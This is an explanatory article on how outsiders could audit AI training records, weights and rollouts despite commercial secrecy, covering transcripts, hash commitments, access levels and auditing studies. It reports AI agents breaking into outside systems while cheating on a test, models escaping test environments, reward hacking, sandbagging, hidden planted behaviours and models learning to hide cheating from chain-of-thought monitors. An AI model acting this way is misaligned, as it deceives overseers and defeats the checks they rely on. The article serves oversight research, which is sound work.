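# Auditing AI training when the weights and training records are secret

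## What would an auditor of AI training inspect?

Auditing AI training means checking a developer's claims about how much computation it used to make a model, which data the model learned from, and what behaviour the training rewarded. A regulator might need such a check to enforce a law, and two rival states might need one before either will trust the other to keep an agreement. The evidence is in the model itself and the records of its training. Auditing is difficult mostly because developers keep both secret.

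This was mainly a research topic until it became a practical concern in 2026. AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), both companies have since committed to bringing in outside experts to examine their safety practices.

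### What training leaves behind

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy or modify the model. Training starts with random weights, so the model's first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run repeats this step on successive batches up to millions of times, using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

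Later stages use the same kind of step on different material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

An auditor cannot tell from a model's finished weights which documents the model saw or what the grader rewarded, so the auditor needs training records. The most important of these is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, points out that developers already save checkpoints routinely. An audit could therefore start with a kind of record that already exists.

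The standard description of the full record comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs. He calls it the training transcript and writes it as T = {M, D, W}:

- M is the settings: everything needed to reproduce the run apart from the data, including the measure of error and the random seed (the short number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices, such as the starting weights). Choi and colleagues add the design of the model and possibly details of the software and hardware.
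- D is the training data, in batches, in the order in which the model saw them.
- W is the series of checkpoints saved along the way.

The order of the data matters because each update starts from the weights that the last one left. The same documents in a different order lead to different weights. Slightly simplified, Choi and colleagues write the link between two neighbouring checkpoints as

W₂ = R(W₁, D₁, M, c)

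where R is the training program, D₁ the data used between the two checkpoints, and c a small amount of noise from the hardware, because of which no two runs end in exactly the same numbers. A transcript is therefore a chain of claims, and somebody with enough chips could test any link of it by repeating that short stretch of training.

The bulk of the transcript can be enormous. Shavit reckons that each checkpoint may need terabytes of storage, partly because a usable one should include the state of the optimizer as well as the weights. (The optimizer is the part of the program that decides the size of each update. The common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every single weight, and without them the next stretch of training would not come out the same.)

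### Rollouts, which people also call transcripts

A rollout is the record of a model's reasoning, the commands it ran and the answer it gave in one attempt at a task. Evaluators often call this a transcript. Tom's Guide reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes to examine transcripts after an incident, and there the word refers to rollouts. A training transcript is instead a record of how the weights were produced.

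The two overlap only in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. Those rollouts are therefore part of D, and nobody could repeat that part of training without them. Rollouts from a safety test, or from employees using the model at work, never changed the weights, so they are not part of the training transcript.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, proposes three levels of access for evaluators in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). At the first level, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. At the second, it examines the inputs to training, including the rollouts and the environments (the simulated settings in which the model practises). At the third, the developer hands over a record of what it noticed going wrong during the run and what it changed in response.

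That last record falls outside T, but it can matter a good deal. Suppose the developer notices that the model has found a way to fool the grader. The developer repairs the grader, goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues training from there. The finished model's training transcript can be complete and accurate and still omit the abandoned branch, because nobody needs that branch to reproduce the finished model. Apollo Research worries that many such repairs, even if each is reasonable, could together train the model to stop showing warning signs without removing their cause.

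An auditor would also want to inspect checkpoints from the middle of a run, because a tendency might appear during training and no longer be visible by release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI has agreed to open part of this material. On 16 November 2026 it announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and technical documentation, subject to "what each evaluation needs", according to OpenAI's general list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The description of METR's own access, reproduced in thezvi's blog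 post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is narrower. It covers samples of checkpoints, rollouts from training and testing, and monitoring records, for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. With only these, METR could study how the model behaved at different stages but could not repeat the training. In October METR had said that evaluators should ideally have an employee's access to the codebase, including training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

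An auditor can check a training transcript by repeating a stretch of training and comparing the numbers, but checking rollouts means reading them and judging what the model was doing. There can be far too many rollouts for people to read. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had to give much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

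### The developer and the verifier

Every check involves a developer, which trained the model and has to show that it followed some rule or made a true claim, and a verifier, which checks this. Shavit borrows terms from cryptography and calls them the Prover and the Verifier. He considers domestic oversight, where the verifier is a government that can demand records and punish a company that breaks the rules, and international oversight, where the verifier is another state or a body acting for several states.

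How much the verifier needs to see depends on what it fears the developer might do. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This is fairly pessimistic about the developer's honesty, since it allows for forged records and even for a developer that spends more on the forgery than it spent on training, but it does assume that the developer minds being caught. A high chance of detection, rather than certainty, should therefore be enough to deter cheating, as with tax audits. A developer that refuses to take part would no longer appear compliant.

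The assumption fits a company under a regulator better than it fits a state that has decided to abandon an agreement and does not care whether others find out. It also leaves out developers that are sincerely mistaken about how their model behaves. Apollo Research considers this a real possibility, because the teams that work on a model's behaviour before release are rushed and have little commercial reason to look for hidden problems. A verifier who examines the records might find such a problem with the developer's full cooperation.

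### Which claims a transcript can settle

Shavit lists four kinds of fact that a verifier could establish from an authentic transcript.

An auditor would first inspect total computation, because it has been a good rough indicator of what a model can do. It can be estimated from M, which gives the size of the model, and D, which gives the amount of data. The usual estimate for ordinary language models is six arithmetic operations per weight per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a law set a reporting threshold at 10²⁵ operations, its developer could not plausibly claim to be under it.

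The second thing an auditor would inspect is the kind of data used in training. A verifier with the training data D can search it, for instance for code that exploits security holes, or for the examples that a developer says it included to make the model safer. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less computation than the original training will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the true one in only a few items. A verifier can therefore more safely certify that most of the data was of a certain kind than that none of it was.

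The third item is the share of training that uses reinforcement learning. Shavit's example is the fraction of training steps. A rule would have to define the share carefully, because the fraction of steps may be very different from the fraction of computation in the same run. A reinforcement learning step can take far more computation than an ordinary step, since the model has to write out all its attempts first.

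The fourth thing an auditor would inspect is test performance. The verifier can run the final weights on agreed tests, or train them a little further on some task to see how easily the model learns it. This requires only the weights, not their history, but the training transcript links those weights to the run being audited. Rules can combine these facts. One of Shavit's examples would cap the test scores of any model that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

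Some of what outsiders want to know in 2026 does not fit this list neatly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The first is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. The evidence for this is in the transcript's environments and graded rollouts, but somebody has to read them and form a view, because the evidence can't be extracted by calculation. Another claim is that the model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally. Even a perfect training transcript would not bear on that claim, because it concerns behaviour outside training.

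A transcript also describes only one run, so a company that disclosed its transcripts could still have trained other models in secret. Shavit acknowledges this limit and tries to address it by monitoring the chips themselves.

### Hashes and commitments

All of this assumes the transcript is genuine. A developer with six months' warning could prepare a more flattering version. The simplest protection is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file.

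At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the 405-billion-weight model takes about 810 gigabytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns it into a 32-byte hash. If the developer changes even the last digit of one weight, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

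Suppose the developer sends those 32 bytes to the verifier in March. The verifier learns practically nothing about the model from them. When the verifier asks to examine the checkpoint in September, the developer produces a file and the verifier hashes it. If the two hashes match, this is the file that existed in March. A hash handed over or published in advance is called a commitment. A single commitment can cover the whole transcript, because the developer can hash every file and then hash the list of hashes. An outsider who suspected that a small settings file held one of a thousand likely combinations could hash all thousand and look for a match, so the developer mixes a secret random number into such files before hashing them.

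A commitment fixes a file's content but does not make it true, so a developer can commit to a forgery. But it has to do so before it knows which tests the verifier will apply, which Shavit counts among the verifier's few natural advantages. He also suggests having the developer commit to its settings and data before training begins. Nobody knows then what weights the run will produce, so the developer cannot devise a false history that leads to them. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until the model has written it. The limitation matters because much of the worry in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning.

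A hash of the weights can't replace the weight file. A verifier who repeats a stretch of training will get weights very close to the developer's, but hardware noise will make them slightly different, so their hash will be completely different. Someone or something has to compare the weights themselves to see that they are close.

So the verifier needs the original files, or at least results computed from them in a way the developer could not have faked. The developer needs to keep that evidence from spreading, and every person or machine that handles it is another possible source of a leak. Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to later work and assume a verifier who may see the data and the weights and will keep them safe. In practice, sorting the files into those that are secret and those that matter for safety does not solve the confidentiality problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's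 call for independent reviews*, on the talks between AI companies and evaluators in October 2026, cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

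## Why do developers resist showing weights and transcripts?

Developers have five main reasons for keeping weights and training transcripts secret. A thief could use the weights, a rival could copy the methods, someone suing the developer could use the data in court, careless disclosure could lead to the loss of legal protection, and foreign states want to steal all of it. Most of these are good reasons to keep the files on the company's systems, but weaker reasons to stop an outsider from examining them there.

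### Stolen weights are a finished product

Training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner explains that whoever steals the weights gets the model's abilities without needing a research team or months of work. Toner leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

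A developer cannot get its weights back once somebody has copied them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes this problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Somebody can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and tracing those descendants is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. The same would be true of a stolen model once somebody had posted it online. Safeguards would not help much, because the committee estimates that stripping them from one Chinese open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars of computing. Some of the checkpoints that an auditor wants never had safeguards, because the developer saved them before safety training.

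Still, open-weight models show that a company can develop AI without keeping its weights secret. Secrecy matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell access to models that nobody else can run. The committee reports that the leading Chinese companies that give weights away are making heavy losses and depend on state support, so they are not an encouraging example for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Stolen weights also lose value over time. According to the committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits (programs that attack a security hole) about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. A thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have gained a lead of about five months in that one skill. That could be long enough to do serious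 damage, but it suggests that letting a verifier examine a model a year after its release would be much less risky. Unfortunately, auditors who want to catch a problem before release need the newest checkpoints, which are worth the most to a thief.

### A training method may fit on a page

The rest of the transcript is valuable because a rival could learn from it how to make a model. Toner calls a model's design, the sequence of its training steps, practical know-how and unpublished research ideas "algorithmic secrets". She says that such a secret may be only a sentence or a few sentences long, and that a thief could lift it from an internal document or a messaging channel. The proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose in a developer's training data are one such secret. A rival could write them down in a few lines, though the developer may have needed months of experiments to find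 them.

People have already tried to steal secrets of this size. Toner reports that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). No court has tried the case, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone couldn't capture weights, but it could record someone explaining a training method in a meeting.

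Rivals learn many training methods without stealing them, because researchers take what they know to new employers. A stolen method is also of limited use to a company without the chips to apply it. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. Only an exceptional training method could make up a shortfall that large. The companies that could exploit a stolen method soonest already have the chips, so Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to guard their methods from each other.

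Rollouts are also sensitive because another developer can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models for distillation, and of trying to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers. Anthropic had earlier attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six companies. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

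If the accusations are right, these companies went to great trouble to collect outputs that were available to any customer. A verifier with access to training rollouts could see more than a customer does, including the model's full reasoning and the score each attempt received.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gained from distillation. The American agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy. Toner, testifying five months before the agencies' advisory, thought it unlikely to be even the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. Transformer says it is also unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Distillation needs a large volume of model output, so an evaluator who reads a few hundred rollouts on the developer's own screens could take away little that is useful for training, while one who left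 with the whole archive could take a great deal.

### Training data can become evidence

The data in a transcript may belong to other people. A publisher may have licensed its archive on condition that the developer doesn't share it, and text from the web contains personal details about people who never agreed to an audit. A verifier could respect both concerns by searching the data on the developer's machines and taking away only the results.

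Lawsuits are a more awkward problem. Conger notes in *Autonomous Threat* that the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that a group of authors brought in California, shows how expensive such a dispute can be. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, so Anthropic did not need the authors' permission for it. But he ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million of them. Later that year the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

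The developer's financial exposure in that case depended mainly on where the files came from. A training transcript would let a claimant identify the books in the data and then ask how the developer had obtained each one. It would also be unusually strong evidence if the developer had used a hash to commit to the data before training, because the hash would show that nobody had altered the record since. A developer therefore has a legal incentive to keep fewer records, at least until a lawsuit obliges it to preserve what it has.

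Besides copyright problems, a transcript could reveal that a developer trained on the output of other companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim by the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. A genuine transcript could settle such a claim, as well as many of the accusations against the Chinese companies.

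Fear of lawsuits over training data is the reason for secrecy that deserves the least sympathy, since the secrecy protects a developer from people it may have wronged, and a court can order the developer to open its data anyway. But it still hinders safety audits. A company being sued over its data has a motive to show a verifier less of it, because the claimant might demand the verifier's notes as well as the developer's files. That motive exists even if the verifier only wants to know what behaviour the training rewarded.

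### The law protects only secrets that their owner guards

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU law has a similar condition. A developer that let visitors browse its training code without restriction could lose the right to sue a rival that copied it.

But companies can take reasonable measures to protect trade secrets and still share them. They routinely show them to suppliers and contractors under confidentiality agreements without losing protection. Toner suggests that an auditor could similarly work inside the company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement, so the information stays largely under the company's control. The law therefore gives developers little reason to refuse access, though it does give them a reason to set conditions on it.

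Publication is riskier, because a method published in an evaluator's report is no longer secret. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and this risk may partly explain why. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

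### Every extra holder is another target

Trade-secret law can reach an employee in California who takes confidential files, but it is much less useful against a foreign intelligence service that already has a copy. In January 2026, a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage for taking such files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

No theft of a leading developer's secret weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, since a careful spy would try to leave no trace and a company that noticed a theft might not announce it. Weights have leaked from people who had permission to hold them. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024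 the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

Suppliers can be a weak point too. Toner reports that in spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American developers. Much of it was probably usable for training. The developers' own defences did not protect the data because Mercor held it on its own systems.

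Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have defined five security levels for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends these levels to developers, but developers' public commitments fall short of the highest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that plans to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually state-level actors", but only once its models show signs of dangerous abilities.

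A developer that could not keep out a determined state has reason to avoid creating more copies of its secrets. But Toner points out that spies can already get at those secrets inside companies, so an audit should be judged by how much risk it adds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that verification without restraint could compromise sensitive information, and they recommend technology that keeps the material confidential during the check.

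Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators' staff who work inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A few embedded staff would add little to the number of people who could leak, since each company already trusts its own researchers with this information, and they also leave for competitors. But someone who worked at both companies would be an unusual risk, because they would know which methods one had and the other lacked. An evaluator that copied files to its own offices would also give attackers a second target, probably a less secure one.

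### What a leak would cost

The table compares the main secrets and gives rough estimates of how long each keeps its value. A sudden advance by a rival could shorten any of these periods.

| Secret | Size | Who gains most | How long it keeps its value | Can the owner undo a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a leading model | Several terabytes | States, criminals and anyone else with the chips to run it | Months to about a year | No; copies spread and nobody can recall them |
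| Training methods and data mixture | From a sentence to a few pages; the full code is larger | Rivals with enough chips for a large run | Until rivals discover them, possibly over several generations of models | No; a court can forbid a company to use them but cannot make people forget |
| Training data | Tens of terabytes, of which the hand-made part is much smaller | Rivals, and people suing the developer | Years | Partly; a court can order known copies deleted |
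| Rollouts | Small individually; billions of tokens for distillation | Developers of weaker models | Months, while the model stays ahead | No, once another model has learned from them |
| Log of faults and repairs | A few pages | Rivals, journalists and regulators | As long as rivals might make the same mistakes | No |

The difference in size makes weights harder to steal than training methods. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that the size of the file would slow a thief down. If a model takes up three terabytes and the outgoing connection carries ten megabits a second, copying the weights would take about four weeks of continuous traffic, which gives the company time to notice and cut the connection. A one-page description of a training method would cross the same connection in a few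 milliseconds, and a thief could also just memorize it.

A company therefore has to protect a method by limiting who learns it. A verifier can test the weights without learning them, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, but cannot unlearn a method after reading the training code. So the settings and code may be harder to show safely than the weights, even though the weights are more valuable to steal.

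### Secrecy can also hide bad news

Critics object that rules meant to keep methods from rivals can also keep embarrassing findings from the public. Toner told the senators that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. There is a similar worry about what companies' own staff can say. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that the researchers dispute the circumstances and worry about the dismissals' effect on employees' freedom to discuss safety. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the information is confidential.

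The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is similarly hard to interpret. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, received a more complete set of rollouts only on the last of three visits to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that a fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. None of this shows that OpenAI hid anything, and gaps in data are fairly common in a hurried investigation.

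Toner thinks evidence of risk and trade secrets are mostly separate, which would make the problem easier to dismiss. According to her, outsiders most need test results, the goals that a model is trained to pursue, the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions sufficient, figures on how far AI is automating AI research, and whistleblowers' reports. She says little of this overlaps with the sensitive material, which is the models themselves and how companies build them. But the person who told Reuters of an overlap said that it can lead to arguments and redactions.

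Both can be right, because the overlap is small for a reader who takes the developer's word but large for one who wants to check it. Toner's list consists largely of conclusions, and a developer can publish a conclusion such as a test score without revealing how it trained the model. To verify the score, however, a verifier may have to check whether the test questions were in the training data. Checking whether training rewarded deception requires the environments and the graders. The sensitive items Toner names (the design, the training recipe, the full datasets and the model) are nearly the same as the contents of Shavit's training transcript.

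The log of faults and repairs that Apollo Research asks for is probably the hardest case. A rival could use an entry about a grader that was fooled to avoid the same mistake, and a journalist could write a story about it. A verifier might learn more from it than from any test score. If the developer redacted the entry as a trade secret, readers of the published report could not tell whether the motive was competition or embarrassment, but an evaluator who had seen the original could form an opinion.

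## How much can be checked without seeing them?

A verifier who uses a model can learn a good deal about what it can do, but much less about how the developer trained it. Some claims about training cannot be checked by any test of the finished model. How much a developer has to disclose therefore depends on which claim it wants others to believe.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes degrees of access using terms from software testing. A verifier with black-box access sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, as a customer does. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds its own category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about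 how the developer built the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

Querying a model is a good way to prove that it has an ability. If a verifier asks for a working cyber exploit and the model writes one, it has that ability even if its developer denies it. A failure proves much less, because another prompt might have worked and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For this reason, black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A refusal is also hard to interpret, since the verifier can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.

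The developer can fix part of this without handing over any files. It can switch off the filters, or offer a version of the model that it never trained to refuse, so that the verifier can measure what a criminal could get by defeating the safeguards. It can also show the verifier the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which developers often hide from customers. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model for cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected cheating much better when it had the chain of thought than when it had only actions and outputs. A chain of thought can leave things out, so one that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence than one that does.

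With the weights and activations, a verifier can run automated attacks that calculate which change to an input would most alter the output. It can look inside the model for signs of a concept that don't appear in the text it produces. It can also train the model a little further on a dangerous task, and if the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This is much stronger evidence that a model cannot do something than a list of failed prompts.

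The verifier can do all of this without its own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a verifier runs any procedure it likes on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. They say this allows every white-box technique they list. A developer worried about theft could therefore permit the most thorough tests of a model without handing over the weights, though it would have to build and secure the interface.

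Verifiers need the training records to check claims about the past, such as what the training rewarded. But a verifier who had read all the training code would still have to run the model to find out whether it can write an exploit. A developer can grant access to the records without letting verifiers run the model, or the reverse.

### What auditors find with different access

Researchers compare kinds of access with auditing games, in which they train a model to have some hidden behaviour and then see who can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early one in 2025, with a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered this aim. A fourth team could only query the model and did not discover it. This is limited evidence that access matters, because only one team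 failed. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game cannot show which of them made the difference.

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the audit thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

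With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model wrote many openings of plain text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The first had the target write the user's next message, and the second dictated the first words of the target's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues class all these tools as black-box because none of them needs access to the weights. But they aren't available in an ordinary chat window, so a verifier might have to ask the developer for them.

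The white-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool altered the activations to make the models more honest, but the models often admitted to faults they did not have. With that tool, the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

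The auditor caused part of the trouble. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features found some related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, and a better auditor might have followed it up, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. These results are better evidence of what an agent of early 2026 could do with a model's internals than of what the internals contain.

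The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their groups best resembles future models, so the 58.0% offers little reassurance. The agent also knew that every model was hiding something, an advantage that a real verifier lacks.

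None of the agent's tools gave it access to the training data. The researchers had planted a behaviour in each of these hardest models using 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. An auditor who could read a few dozen of them would probably have found it in minutes. A real developer's data is far larger and nobody labels the suspicious part, but this example still seems a better argument for access to records than anything in the comparison of black-box and white-box tools.

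Two other experiments suggest that queries work best when a model's written output reveals what auditors are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases. Black-box auditors did best on the models that most often put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, studies models that deliberately do badly on tests. These models could hide their abilities without leaving any sign in their answers or chain of thought. Probes, small programs that look for a pattern in the activations, did relatively well at detecting them, but the team that built the models found ways to make the probes raise false alarms.

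### The case for testing alone

Many of the questions that matter most to the public are about ability, such as whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network. A regulator that sees a model do this in a test has enough reason to delay its release without seeing any training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit and lists several advantages: the evidence concerns the actual system, verifiers can easily repeat the queries, the method works whatever the model's internal design, and it carries less risk than deeper access. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but it is fairly reasonable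 for a simple question about ability.

Black-box tests provide weaker evidence when the result is favourable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes their results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That would be true of a model that could not tell a test from real use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an experiment with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming, covert actions fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the result might be misleading, because models may have become better at recognising an evaluation. More tests of the same kind could not rule this out, since a model that had learned to recognise them would pass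 those too.

A developer that knows the questions in advance can deliberately train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, but it doesn't help if the model can recognise tests in general.

### One claim at every level of access

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under one guideline, automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought. If a grader gives low scores whenever the model writes that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it. Suppose a developer claims that a particular training run followed this guideline, and a verifier wants to check.

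Ordinary queries are useless here, because a model's answers do not reveal what its grader read.

If the developer shows the chain of thought, the verifier can measure monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures this during training and before deployment. This is worth measuring, but it can't establish the claim about graders. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of its recent models' training. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. The monitorability score stayed fairly constant throughout, so a verifier relying on it would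 have approved a run that broke the rule.

The weights don't help much more. A verifier might find activations suggesting that the model is considering something it leaves out of its written reasoning, but this can have other causes. Redwood Research points out that rewarding only a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, and that a model trained on an older model's writing may inherit the older model's habits.

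To check the claim, the verifier has to look at both the code that assembles each grader's input and the inputs themselves. A verifier who reads only the code could miss accidental exposure of the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time, even though Anthropic's engineers had all the code. OpenAI found its own cases by building an automatic detector and running it over past training runs. A verifier could run a similar detector over the saved grader inputs.

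Even a random sample would be quite effective at finding errors. If 1.5% of a run's rollouts went to a faulty grader, a random sample of 300 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 0.1%, the verifier would need about 4,600 for the same chance. The sample has to cover the whole run, because an earlier error at Anthropic affected far fewer rollouts, mostly near the end of training.

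This check does not require the weights, and the verifier could run it on the developer's machines and take away only a count. The agreement Apollo Research signed with OpenAI in November 2026 covers "relevant training data", which may or may not include the grader inputs.

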